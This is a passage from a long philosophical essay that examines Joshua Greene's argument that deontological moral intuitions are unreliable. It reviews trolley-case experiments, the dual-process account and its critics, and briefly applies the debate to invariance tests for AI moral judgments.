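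The verdicts themselves are some evidence that the feature matters. The philosopher Peter Königs, in a 2020 paper quoted in Butterfill's lecture notes on debunking arguments, says that when similar cases prompt different intuitions, people normally assume the intuitions have picked up a moral difference. They stop trusting the intuitions if the cause turns out to be a factor "that lacks moral significance". But a defender of the verdicts could keep to the normal assumption and argue that pushing a man with a pole is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor, that the two acts differ only in personal force, and that personal force therefore matters. She accepts all of Greene's data but disagrees with him about whether a general intuition, that personal force is irrelevant, should give way to intuitions about particular cases or the other way round. Greene's advantage is that a deontologist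 who learns where her feeling comes from might disown it herself, as he expects many would.

### How much of this needs an experiment?

Greene and Berker are closer on neuroscience than their papers' titles suggest. Greene writes that his argument is "not about neuroscience". It uses brain scans only to support the dual-process account, which other evidence could support just as well. Berker allows that scans could offer clues. Suppose that a brain region is active when people consider footbridge-like dilemmas, and that outside ethics the same region responds differently to intentional acts and accidents. A researcher might then check whether intention is what sets the dilemmas apart. Berker says the scans have nothing more to contribute once the researcher has found out.

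Surveys that randomly assign people to different versions of a case are harder to do without. Philosophers varied trolley cases for decades before anyone ran an experiment, and a philosopher who imagines the pole and then the trapdoor can notice that he minds the pole more and conclude that something is wrong. But he is one person with theories to defend, he compares the versions side by side, and he may be mistaken about what causes his reaction. The experiment doesn't depend on anyone's knowing the cause. Before 2009 it would have been reasonable to guess that the cause was physical contact, and the pole case suggests that it mostly isn't.

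### Which verdict is at fault?

If the modest argument is right, people's verdicts on the pole and the trapdoor can't all be correct. To debunk deontology, Greene would have to show that the verdict against pushing is the mistake. Dale and Gawronski set out an intermediate argument meant to show this, adapted from the philosopher Norbert Paulo. Its first two premises are that people tend to judge in a utilitarian way in cases like the switch and in a deontological way in cases like the footbridge, and that the footbridge cases involve more personal contact. The other two are that the level of personal involvement strongly influences verdicts and that it is morally irrelevant. The conclusion is that people's deontological verdicts are somewhat unreliable.

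This argument is invalid because its premises imply only that a difference in personal involvement causes a difference in verdicts. The mistaken verdicts could equally be those about the switch case, as Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell pointed out in 2012. According to Dale and Gawronski, Greene himself acknowledged the problem in 2014, when he asked whether people are oversensitive to personal force in the footbridge case or undersensitive to it in the switch case.

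Greene attempts an answer in his 2010 notes. Consequentialist reasoning about trolley cases depends only on the number of deaths, which is the same whether Joe uses a pole or a trapdoor. This reasoning therefore can't be what makes people treat the two cases differently. The difference must come from the intuitive response, and Greene concludes that this response is at fault.

This identifies what makes the verdicts differ, but that may not be what makes one of them mistaken. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off when there is smoke in the kitchen but not when there is smoke in the cellar. Which room the smoke is in makes no difference to whether there is a fire, so the alarm is sensitive to something irrelevant. Its mistake is failing to go off when the cellar is burning. Similarly, if killing one person to save five is wrong, then the feeling that stops people from pushing the man is correct,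 and the mistake is that the trapdoor case doesn't trigger it. Greene can blame the feeling only if he also assumes that people are right to approve of using the trapdoor, which a deontologist will not grant.

Berker argues that a deontologist can make the same kind of complaint against consequentialist intuitions that Greene makes against hers. She can say that anyone who counts only deaths ignores the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to some people doesn't make up for a loss to another person who gains nothing. Failing to respond to a relevant feature is as much a fault as responding to an irrelevant one. Greene regards the two sides as asymmetrical, because people can always say why they count lives but often can't say why they refuse to push. That asymmetry may be real, but it concerns how people arrive at their judgments, and someone can be clear about a rule that leaves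 out something important.

A person who accepts that personal force is irrelevant can make her verdicts consistent by approving of the killing in both the pole and trapdoor cases, or by condemning it in both. Greene admits that his argument leaves the second option open, and that deontological thinking could be generally right and merely "imperfectly implemented in our intuitions". An invariance test doesn't favor either option. If a designer pairs the two cases and requires J(a) = J(b), an AI system passes whether it approves of both killings or condemns both. If personal force is irrelevant, a system that fails has made a mistake, but the designer can't tell from the test which verdict to correct. Greene tries to settle which option is right with a different argument, about moral problems that are too new for gut reactions to handle.

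### Influence and reasons

Personal force could influence a verdict without being anyone's reason for it. Suppose an editor likes an essay better when it is printed in a clear font. If she infers from the font that the essay is good, her opinion is worthless. More likely, she never thought about the font, but it made her read patiently enough to notice a good argument, and that argument is her reason for liking the essay. She might have missed the argument in a less readable font, but it would have been just as good.

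Locke (2020), in *The Normative Significance of Cognitive Science Reconsidered*, uses this distinction against Greene. Locke holds that the research shows, at best, that some deontological judgments are sensitive to factors people consider irrelevant. In Locke's view, this alone doesn't undermine the judgments, but it would if people also treated those factors as reasons for them. Locke thinks cognitive science might one day show that people do this, but it hasn't yet.

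This is a good reason not to conclude too quickly that an influence discredits a verdict, but it can't be the whole story, because the jurors in Greene's example may not treat race as a reason either. Many of them would sincerely deny that it crossed their minds, and a defendant could still complain that the verdict was unfair. The influence of race counts against the verdict because it makes jurors more likely to get the answer wrong, even if they never consciously consider it. The clear font makes the editor more likely to get the answer right. So we need to know whether personal force helps people to see what matters or gets in their way, and the experiments can't settle that without some independent idea of the right answer. Until then, learning of the influence should probably lower our confidence in the verdict somewhat, just as learning that we saw a table under a dim red lamp would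 lower our confidence about its colour.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, approaches the same distinction through an example from Greene's earlier work. A woman called Alice goes on many dates and explains her likes and dislikes by the men's wit, kindness and intelligence. But she has approved of every man over six foot four and nobody below that height. Greene concluded that her talk of wit and kindness is rationalisation, and that deontologists are like her because they talk about rights, but whether the harm is up close and personal predicts their verdicts.

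Lott replies that the comparison with Alice stopped working once Greene accepted that people also respond to the distinction between means and side effect. Many deontologists cite this distinction as their reason, so their stated reason does influence their judgments. Alice would be a fairer comparison if her choices depended on wit and kindness as well as height. She would then know herself less well than she thought, but her explanation wouldn't be entirely made up. Lott accepts that the experiments show people's judgments depend partly on factors they were unaware of and consider irrelevant.

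Lott's broader claim is that to find out whether a judgment is justified, we have to look for a justification, and psychology doesn't help with that. He applies this to Greene's example of siblings who met as adults, fell in love and can't have children together. Greene argues that if people condemn the relationship because of a feeling that evolved to prevent genetic disease, and have no other justification for condemning it, they have no reason to think it is wrong. Lott objects that the conclusion depends only on the lack of a justification, not on where the feeling came from. People who can explain what is bad about such a relationship may go on condemning it, and those who can't should probably stop, whether or not the feeling evolved to prevent disease.

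The same goes for the distinction between means and side effect. Greene suspects that philosophers wrote it into a principle simply because it matched their intuitions. Lott agrees that this alone would be poor support for a principle, but he points to philosophers who offer more. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a victim as a means treats him as material for a purpose he doesn't share, which violates an ideal of people living together as equals. Ralph Wedgwood argued that an agent is more deeply involved in the consequences she intends than in those she merely foresees, and that reasons against an act grow stronger with her involvement. If either defence succeeds, the principle's agreement with gut reactions doesn't discredit it.

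Lott seems right that a good justification would take priority over any account of where an intuition came from. But his either-or is too simple, because he treats a bare intuition as if it counted for nothing until somebody has found the value behind it, and values need support too. We soon run out of reasons why it is good for people to live as equals, as Kahane observed about the badness of pain. At that point intuitions are the evidence, so it is worth knowing what produced them. Lott anticipates part of this objection and answers that nothing in the data shows that automatic reactions produced ideas like Quinn's. So far that is true, since the experiments concern verdicts on cases.

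Verdicts that depend on personal force do badly by Lott's own standard. Greene expects any deontologist to disavow a "principle of personal force", and neither Quinn nor Wedgwood, as Lott presents them, defends one. Anyone who still thinks it is worse to push the man with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor therefore has to rely on the intuition alone, or argue that pushing goes along with something else that matters.

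### Promises, lies and taxes

Trolley cases are a small part of ethics, but Greene's original conclusion was about deontological intuitions in general. Richard Dean objects to this generalization in *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* (2010). Greene's evidence concerns an alarm-like reaction to hurting someone directly. Dean lists duties that many people accept and that don't involve direct harm, such as keeping promises, not shoplifting items one could easily afford, paying income tax and feeding one's children properly. Only one of the Ten Commandments forbids direct violence. Since lying and tax evasion don't trigger the alarm-like reaction, that reaction can't be what makes people think they are wrong.

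Greene's own materials include deontological verdicts in cases that his studies associated with less emotional brain activity. In one dilemma that he classified as impersonal, someone who wants an eye transplant could pay an illegal surgeon to abduct a stranger and remove one of his eyes. According to Dean, 97% of Greene's subjects judged this inappropriate, as most deontologists would. Dean says many deontological theories would condemn the proposed act in at least six of the nineteen impersonal dilemmas.

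Dean doubts that it would help Greene to extend the argument to other emotions, such as disgust. An emotion that leads us to condemn plagiarism would have to come before the moral judgment, which rules out guilt, and it is hard to think of one that evolved early. If the argument included enough emotions to cover all of deontology, those emotions would also often conflict, for example when a teacher's duty to mark essays carefully competes with her duty to spend time with her children. If she settles the conflict by thinking it over, her conclusion is no longer a simple expression of emotion.

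Paulo's *In Search of Greene's Argument* (2018) also finds the original argument "far too wide in scope", since Greene offers no evidence for its premise outside the cases he studied. Paulo reconstructs three arguments from Greene's writings and considers two of them sound, including one against deontology, but adds that they don't cast doubt on deontology in the traditional sense. This qualification matters because Greene has suggested that "deontology" really refers to a psychological kind, the verdicts of the emotional system, even though philosophers believe it refers to a type of theory. Berker finds this about as credible as the suggestion that "Goldbach's conjecture" refers to digestion. Either way, an argument against those verdicts is an argument against Kant only if his theory depends on them. Dean doubts that it does, because Kant rejected the method of starting from intuitions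 about cases and published his detailed account of particular duties twelve years after his general principle.

Greene has two replies. He regards the personal force result as a first step and predicts that, as science uncovers the other factors that pull people away from consequentialism, everyone will recognise them all as irrelevant. He also argues that any evidence against intuitions helps consequentialists, since the best-known objections to their theory rest on intuitions. Robert Nozick, for instance, imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximising welfare would mean giving it everything. Most people find this outcome absurd. But Nozick's example involves no pushing, so evidence that pushing distorts people's judgment gives no particular reason to distrust their intuition about it. It would if the distortion were typical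 of moral intuitions, but Dean disputes that it is.

For each new kind of verdict, a debunking argument needs fresh support for both its premises: that the feature affects the verdict, and that the feature is morally irrelevant. Singer argued that it can't matter morally how far away a person in need is. Frances Kamm, a deontologist, wrote a pair of cases to isolate distance. In both, many children are drowning and someone can save one by putting $500 into a machine that scoops the child out. The pond is next to her in one version and in a distant part of the country in the other. Greene reports that a student of his found, in an undergraduate thesis, that mere distance affects people's sense of obligation. But Butterfill, citing a 2013 study by Nagel and Waldmann that set out to separate distance from the things that usually accompany it, tells his students that distance is not what makes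 the difference in their judgments. If so, the debunking argument fails even if Singer is right, because its causal premise is false.

### Why the argument can't supply a list of irrelevant features

A designer of invariance tests cannot identify irrelevant features just by surveying people to see which features change their verdicts. The number of people on the track changes verdicts, and so does whether the man in the way consented to die, but nobody concludes that numbers and consent are irrelevant. The survey results for numbers and for personal force would look the same, and only a prior opinion about what matters lets us treat one effect as a sign of good judgment and the other as a sign of bias.

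Regina Rini argued in 2016 that debunking a moral judgment by appeal to its psychological cause leads to a regress. Claiming that a psychological process fails to track the moral truth requires a moral judgment, here that personal force is irrelevant. That judgment also has a psychological cause, and someone may ask whether that cause is a good one. Answering requires another moral judgment, with its own cause, and so on. Butterfill assumes in his course that Rini's objection succeeds, but invites students to show that it fails.

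In practice people stop the regress wherever they agree, and for some features this is reasonable. Almost everyone who thinks about it accepts that a defendant's race shouldn't affect his sentence, and they can give reasons. Given that premise, an experiment can usefully show that people, or AI systems, are breaking a rule they endorse. Personal force is a harder case, because there is less support for the premise that it is irrelevant, and many people's verdicts conflict with that premise. A designer who cites Greene's experiments as her reason for listing personal force as irrelevant is arguing in a circle, because Greene had to assume that it was irrelevant before he could count the verdicts as errors.

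## Do some moral verdicts come from a less reliable kind of thinking?

If personal force is morally irrelevant, people's verdicts on pushing a man and on dropping him through a trapdoor can't all be right, but the experiments don't show which ones are wrong. Greene tries to settle this by looking at the kind of thinking behind each verdict. He holds that people disapprove of pushing because of a quick emotional response, that those who approve reach their verdict by slower reasoning, and that the quick response deserves less trust on certain problems.

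The psychological half of the argument is the dual-process account, the theory that fast automatic responses and slow controlled reasoning produce different moral judgments. Automatic responses take no effort, and people usually can't tell what set them off. Controlled reasoning takes effort and gets worse when someone is doing something else at the same time. Many psychologists draw a similar distinction for thinking in general, and Greene adds a match between the two kinds of thinking and two kinds of verdict. When someone considers pushing the man off the footbridge, a strong negative feeling competes with the thought that it is better to save more lives, and the feeling usually determines the verdict. Flipping a switch sets off a weaker feeling, so people judge by the number of lives saved.

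As Berker points out, the picture of reason fighting passion was already commonplace when David Hume attacked it in the eighteenth century. Greene's version is surprising because he links deontology with feeling and consequentialism with reason, while philosophers have usually done the reverse.

### Brain scans

Greene's team began with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygenated blood to estimate how active each part of the brain is. The signal is too noisy to compare only two dilemmas, so the researchers used several dozen stories. They sorted the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, meant to resemble the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones, meant to resemble the switch case. For their 2001 paper, two groups of nine people lay in the scanner, read 53 or 61 stories each, and pressed a button to say whether the proposed act was appropriate. A 2004 paper added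 32 people.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that other research had linked to emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which are linked to abstract reasoning.

Activity in a brain area is shaky evidence of a particular mental process. Even if reasoning always activates an area, other processes may activate it too. Dale and Gawronski add that the pattern was less tidy than the summary suggests, since some "reasoning" areas were more active for the footbridge dilemma and some "emotional" areas for the switch dilemma. Berker points out that activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. Greene responded that both kinds of verdict involve emotion,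 but that the emotions behind deontological verdicts work like an alarm and those behind consequentialist verdicts more like a currency. Berker replies that Greene's only evidence for this contrast is how the cases feel to Greene. Still, Berker thinks the posterior cingulate result complicates Greene's account without refuting it.

How the researchers sorted the dilemmas was a bigger problem. They used Greene's 2001 definition of a personal dilemma, which covers Berker's wheeled platform even though Berker expects most people to accept pushing it. Berker adapted the case from Frances Kamm's lazy Susan case, in which someone saves five people by turning the giant turntable they sit on, which rams a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible too. Many of the other stories didn't set a deontological option against a consequentialist one. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional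 moral philosophers to classify 41 of the stories, a majority saw that conflict in only 15.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, replies that a completely wrong criterion for personal dilemmas wouldn't show that the dual-process account is wrong, because on that account the footbridge case triggers a strong feeling, whichever feature is responsible. This defends the theory but not all of its evidence, since comparing two badly sorted sets of dilemmas reveals little about two kinds of verdict. The 2004 paper contains a better comparison. Among the personal dilemmas that people found difficult, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when they gave the consequentialist answer. This result doesn't depend on how personal dilemmas differ from impersonal ones, although the worry about inferring mental processes from active brain areas remains.

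### The response times that disappeared

The dual-process account also predicts that people who approve of pushing will take longer to answer than people who refuse, because they have to overcome a feeling first. In the 2001 data, answers of "appropriate" to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and answers of "inappropriate" took 5.0. There was no comparable gap for impersonal dilemmas, where people have no strong feeling to overcome. Greene and Singer both relied heavily on this result.

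The gap between approval and disapproval times came from how the researchers averaged. Their personal dilemmas included stories that were hardly dilemmas, such as one in which a young architect could push his despicable boss off a building and make it look like an accident. Almost everybody rejected these quickly. Suppose ten people answer two questions. On the first, a real dilemma, five approve and five disapprove, and everyone takes 7 seconds. On the second, about the boss, all ten disapprove after 4 seconds. Pooling the answers gives an average of 7 seconds for approval and (5 × 7 + 10 × 4) / 15 = 5 seconds for disapproval, even though approval and disapproval took equally long on the only question where people disagreed.

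The right method is to compare the two answers within each question and then average the differences. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the effect disappeared among the genuine dilemmas. Greene accepted this and called the original result an artifact.

Greene then had to explain why consequentialist answers aren't slower if they take more reasoning. In a later experiment, he split the participants by how often they gave consequentialist answers. Those who rarely gave them were slower when they did, as his account predicts, but those who gave them often were faster with them than with deontological answers. He suggests that the two groups may cancel out. This is a reasonable guess, but he made it after the fact and leaves it to future research. It may also be a problem for his account, because people who often give consequentialist answers,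 and give them quickly, perhaps don't need much reasoning to reach them.

### Load, mood and brain damage

In the later experiment, people answered some of the dilemmas under cognitive load, that is, while doing a second, mentally demanding task. If consequentialist verdicts depend on controlled reasoning, the extra task should interfere with them but not with deontological verdicts. In 2008 Greene's team reported that load slowed consequentialist answers and had no significant effect on the speed of deontological ones. The team used only dilemmas in which the harmful act had a clear benefit and people disagreed about it, so cases like the boss on the building can't explain the result.

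The account also predicts that cognitive load will make people give fewer consequentialist answers, but it didn't. Greene's team suggested that participants were making an effort to overcome the interference. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a consequentialist verdict.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which impairs emotion, provide further evidence. In a 2007 study by Koenigs, Young and colleagues, they gave about five times as many consequentialist answers to the difficult personal dilemmas as other people did. Greene also cites an experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno, who showed people either a comedy clip or a dull documentary. Those who watched the comedy were more willing to push the man, but no more willing to flip the switch. The natural explanation is that a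 good mood weakened their emotional reaction against pushing him.

Two critics of these results, Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza, noted that the 2007 patients also had damage to part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area that is supposed to do the reasoning, so emotion wasn't the only thing impaired. Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, mentions an experiment with the opposite result, in which a drug that reduces bodily arousal made people's judgments more deontological.

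Kahane largely grants that deontological verdicts are linked to quick or emotional responses, which much of the evidence supports, including the evidence from patients. He finds much less evidence linking consequentialist verdicts to reasoning. Some studies found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, or have more working memory, give more consequentialist answers, but such people may differ from others in many ways. In some of these studies, the link appeared only in dilemmas where the victim was going to die anyway, and many deontologists would approve of the killing in those cases too.

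### Why distrust a quick response?

Even if the dual-process account is right, it doesn't follow that deontological verdicts are less reliable. Berker examines two arguments for that conclusion. One is that deontological intuitions come from emotion and consequentialist ones from reasoning, so only the consequentialist ones have any force. This needs further support, because many philosophers have thought that emotions help us see what matters. The other is that emotional processes outside ethics tend to rely on quick, unreliable shortcuts, and so presumably do the same inside it. But psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability goes wrong because they know the right answer from mathematics, while in ethics people disagree about what the right answer is.

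Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, gives a better reason. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient and usually good enough, but they can't adjust to a situation that nobody designed them for. Put into steps, his argument is:

1. Automatic responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience.
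2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar, in the sense that all of this experience is inadequate for them. So we should rely on controlled reasoning more, and on automatic responses less, when we deal with them.
3. Deontological verdicts come mainly from automatic responses, and consequentialist verdicts mainly from controlled reasoning.
4. So on unfamiliar problems, we should trust consequentialist verdicts more than deontological ones.

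Greene calls the norm in step 2 the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, because it would be a miracle if we had good instincts about a problem that nothing had prepared us for. He counts climate change, global poverty, terrorism and trolley cases among these unfamiliar problems. If the argument works, it fills the gap in the argument from personal force by showing that the verdict against pushing is the one to correct.

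Greene's argument doesn't require emotions to be bad in general. He thinks automatic responses are often a good guide in everyday life, where keeping promises and not hitting people are sound habits. He can also doubt people's reaction to the footbridge case without first knowing the right answer, because he only needs to know how they came by the reaction.

### Training and its limits

Step 1 is the most secure. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, restates it with a distinction from computer science. A *model-based* learner learns what causes what and uses this to work out which action will reach its goal. A *model-free* learner attaches good or bad feelings directly to actions, depending on how they turned out before.

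In an experiment that Greene takes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take the rat away, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions it goes on pressing, though a rat that pressed *in order to* get food would stop. Training has attached a good feeling to the act of pressing, and the feeling remains when the rat no longer wants food.

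Greene suspects that something similar happens in the footbridge case. Violent acts such as shoving someone off a height nearly always turn out badly, so people learn to feel that they are wrong. In the story, this shove will save five lives, but the feeling doesn't adjust. In his phrase, such intuitions may give "the right answers to the wrong questions". Greene earlier gave a larger role to an innate response to personal harm. He now thinks that learning plays the main role, but that this does little to vindicate the feeling, because any process that attaches values directly to actions has the same weakness.

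The theory also explains how an act as old and familiar as shoving can be part of an unfamiliar problem, because a shove that reliably saves five people is unfamiliar.

Greene states two conditions for good intuitions. Learners need data that are representative of the cases they will face later. For example, someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may not be ready for ice fishing in Manitoba. They also need a trainer whose feedback matches the right values. The second condition is harder to apply to ethics than the first, since judging a trainer requires some view of what is valuable. Misleading feedback is a problem for reasoning, too. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains an undetectable slow poison. He accepts that a model-based rat would also eat it, though that rat could at least take in the information if someone could explain it.

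### Which problems are unfamiliar?

Nobody can inspect the history of every intuition, so Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar. According to Lott's detailed account of the 2014 argument, we may make an educated guess that a problem is unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do and this doesn't seem to come from a disagreement about non-moral facts.

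The recency of a moral problem is a sensible but rough sign that our intuitions about it are unreliable. Identity theft is recent, but we can probably judge it well enough using our feelings about ordinary theft. Recency matters only if what is new about a problem has broken the connection between what people react to and what makes the act good or bad. To find out whether it has, we need to know what people are reacting to, which the personal-force experiments investigate for one family of cases.

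Disagreement is a more doubtful sign that a problem is unfamiliar. If two people agree on the facts but have opposite gut feelings about what to do, at least one of the feelings is presumably wrong. But this argument proves too much for Greene's purposes, because consequentialist and deontological philosophers also disagree after decades of careful reasoning, so by the same logic at least one side's reasoning is wrong. People have also argued about punishment and war for thousands of years, so a test that classes those problems as unfamiliar is measuring controversy rather than lack of experience. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity and thinks he should give it up. That may go too far, because the notion makes good sense for the rat and the footbridge, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether our experience is adequate for a new problem.

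Another problem is that reasoning doesn't have to lead to consequentialism. A philosopher who thinks for a long time about what people owe each other and concludes that pushing is wrong has used her manual mode. Greene replies that she has only used it to organise feelings she already had, and that anyone unwilling to approve of pushing is still governed by automatic settings. This reply makes his claim nearly impossible to refute, because no amount of thought that led someone to reject pushing would count as reasoning. Independent evidence about how the philosopher reached her view would help, and Greene does cite an experiment in which the order of the cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed. But that shows only that some feelings influence some principles, and Greene needs this to be true of deontology in general.

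### Can consequentialist answers be intuitive?

Step 3 has drawn the most criticism from psychologists. Kahane argues that the research confuses the difference between consequentialist and deontological answers with the difference between counterintuitive and intuitive ones. In the footbridge case, most people find the consequentialist answer counterintuitive. If approving of pushing takes more mental work, the reason may be that it is hard to go against any intuition.

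To separate whether a verdict is consequentialist from whether it is counterintuitive, Kahane looks for cases where the consequentialist verdict is the intuitive one. Kant held that one must not lie even to prevent a murder, but most people find it obvious that one should lie, which has the better outcome. Here the deontological verdict is the counterintuitive one. Greene's account seems to predict that even in this case, judging that one should lie takes controlled reasoning and judging that one should not doesn't. Kahane predicts that whichever verdict is counterintuitive will take controlled reasoning, which in this case is the verdict against lying.

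Kahane and colleagues tested this in a 2012 imaging study. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective judgments and called a judgment intuitive if at least 13 of them made it. They then compared intuitive with counterintuitive judgments, including both utilitarian and deontological judgments in each group. Kahane concludes that there is nothing distinctively utilitarian about the deliberation in trolley cases. Their brain evidence is no easier to interpret than Greene's, but the criticism doesn't depend on it, because the original studies didn't separate the difference between utilitarian and deontological judgments from the difference between intuitive and counterintuitive ones.

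Greene might say that refusing to lie to a murderer is rare and comes from loyalty to a philosophical theory. Kahane answers that non-philosophers make counterintuitive deontological judgments too. He also notes that Greene has traced consequentialist judgments to an immediate emotional response to harm. In another study, Kahane adds, Greene found that most people's intuitive response is to cooperate and that selfishness takes more thought.

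In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first under time pressure and cognitive load, then after as much thought as they wanted. Most people who ended with a consequentialist answer had already given it the first time. That is difficult to explain if consequentialist answers come from correcting a deontological reflex, and Dale and Gawronski list the paper among those that are hard to reconcile with the dual-process account. The finding fits better with the idea that people have both intuitions at once and that the strength of each differs from person to person.

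Greene's own results had pointed the same way, since the participants who often gave consequentialist answers gave them quickly. His 2017 paper contains two replies he could use. The first is that he never thought an automatic response settles the verdict by itself, only that it competes with the thought that it is better to save more lives. The second is that some moral intuitions may be model-based, like a rat's mental map of a maze, but would still be inflexible, because people can't inspect and adjust a process they aren't aware of. But if this reply protects the theory from Bago and De Neys, it also takes away the advantage of the consequentialist verdict. When someone answers "push" in a few seconds while memorising something else, her answer is an unexamined intuition about an unfamiliar case, and by Greene's principle we should be wary of it.

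### Three things inside one answer

Dale and Gawronski object to step 3 using the CNI model, a statistical tool that Gawronski helped to create. Trolley cases mix up several influences on people's answers. Someone may say "yes" to pushing the large man out of indifference to him, and Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that people high in psychopathic traits say "yes" more often than others. The deontological option in a trolley case is nearly always to do nothing, so someone who says "no" may object to the killing or may just prefer to leave things alone.

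The model gets round this by using four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director in a developing country has to deal with a foreign student who has caught a rare, contagious virus:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids the act** | Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and old people | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
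| **A norm requires the act** | Send her home for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus |

A trolley case belongs in the top left cell. Someone who cares only about consequences acts only in the left column, someone who cares only about norms acts only in the bottom row, and someone who always prefers inaction never acts.

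The model turns this into probabilities. With probability C, a person answers according to consequences. If she doesn't, then with probability N she answers according to the norm. If she does neither, then with probability I she chooses inaction whatever the story. Let R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the chance that she acts for no reason to do with consequences or norms. Then the chance of choosing to act is:

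- forbidden, more good than harm: C + R
- forbidden, more harm than good: R
- required, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)N + R
- required, more harm than good: (1 − C)N + R

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves C, and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. The model therefore fails if the two differences are far apart in the data.

If sensitivity to consequences (C) is 0.3, sensitivity to norms (N) is 0.5 and the general preference for inaction (I) is 0.6, then the probability of acting out of neither concern (R) is 0.14, and 44% of people would act in the trolley-like cell. If only I changes, to 0.8, R falls to 0.07 and 37% would act. A researcher who used only trolley cases would see consequentialist answers drop by 7 percentage points and might well conclude that people were reasoning less about outcomes, even though their concern for outcomes and norms had not changed.

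In two studies from 2017, Gawronski and colleagues found that cognitive load made people less willing to act in trolley-like dilemmas. Load raised I, their general reluctance to act, but didn't lower C, their sensitivity to consequences. In two further studies, greater levels of what the researchers called personal involvement raised I and lowered N, sensitivity to norms. If deontological verdicts come from an emotional alarm, and involvement makes the alarm louder, N should have gone up.

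Greene could reply that the alarm is reflected in I, since an alarm about doing harm would make people reluctant to act. Dale and Gawronski think this leads to contradiction. Following norms is also deontological, so one kind of deontological response would increase with involvement while another decreased. A 2018 study also found that making people happy lowered N but did not change I. If happiness works by calming the alarm, as the comedy-clip experiment is supposed to show, then the alarm is reflected in N rather than I. Dale and Gawronski conclude that nobody can tie deontological verdicts as a class to the automatic system, so step 3 is untenable and the rest of Greene's argument fails too.

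The load result is a real problem for Greene, although he could reply that people use reasoning to overcome their reluctance to act. The involvement result is weaker evidence than it seems. Gawronski and colleagues varied involvement by asking some people whether the act was acceptable and others whether they would do it. Dale and Gawronski admit in a note that these questions differ in other ways. More importantly, switching between these questions doesn't change whether anybody gets pushed, so the studies didn't test the trigger in Greene's theory. Using the model to compare stories with and without personal force would be a fairer test.

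Measurement error is less of a worry. Gawronski and Ng report that people's scores on C and N were stable over a month (correlations of .81 and .84), while their scores on I were not (.41). That makes I a poor measure of individuals, but such noise tends to make differences between groups harder to detect, and the differences in I appeared anyway.

Dale and Gawronski are probably right that deontological verdicts are not automatic in general. A response to a specific kind of violence could still be automatic. Greene's argument would then apply to verdicts about pushing people off footbridges, but not to most of deontology.

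### What is left if the psychology changes

Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, raises a different doubt about step 3. He argues that Greene assumes the brain has separate modules, each doing its own job. Many researchers now see the brain as one changing system of overlapping networks. Bammel doesn't claim to know who is right, but if these researchers are, we can expect only relative differences between the processes behind moral judgments. Greene could accept that, since he concludes only that we should rely *more* on one kind of thinking and *less* on the other. But the smaller the difference is, the less anyone can conclude from it.

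None of these criticisms undermines Steps 1 and 2, which don't mention deontology. It is good advice not to trust a trained feeling where the training no longer applies. Greene remarks that the contrast between fast, efficient thinking and slow, flexible thinking may be what matters for his argument, whatever the mechanism turns out to be.

Without step 3, however, this advice doesn't favour either moral theory. One of the real events behind the CNI dilemmas shows why. In 2014 Americans argued about whether to bring home Kent Brantly, an American doctor who had caught Ebola in Liberia. He was brought home and recovered. Some had said there was a duty to save him. Others had given the consequentialist-sounding answer that it was wrong to risk an outbreak that could kill many more. Fear of the infected is surely among the oldest automatic responses people have, and it doesn't adjust for precautions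 such as isolation wards. Anyone who followed Greene's principle would have distrusted that fear and looked at the actual risk.

Even in the footbridge case, the principle may not support Greene's conclusion. It implies that the feeling against pushing is a poor guide to consequences when a story has reversed the usual ones. A deontologist can agree, since she objects to pushing because it wrongs the man, not because of its consequences. By reasoning about causes, she can work out that five people will live, which she already knew from the story, but not whether saving them justifies killing him. To discredit her view, Greene would have to show that her feeling is only a crude estimate of outcomes. The rat experiments make this plausible but don't prove it.

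The principle also applies to the trapdoor case. People have far less experience of killing by remote switch than by hand, so unfamiliarity is as good a reason to doubt the weak feeling about the trapdoor as to doubt the strong feeling about the pole.

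## Does an evolutionary origin discredit an intuition?

Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems applies whether a feeling evolved or was acquired in childhood, because either kind can mislead someone in a new situation. The earlier argument he and Singer gave depends on evolution, since it traced the aversion to pushing to natural selection.

Singer and Greene use evolutionary explanations to discredit some intuitions while still relying on others, such as the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Other philosophers, above all Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, use these explanations to challenge all moral beliefs at once. They ask whether there can be moral truths independent of what people feel and, if so, whether anyone could know them. Anyone who wants to discard just one intuition has to address this global argument, because the reasoning against that intuition may apply to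 every moral belief.

### Pushing and punishing

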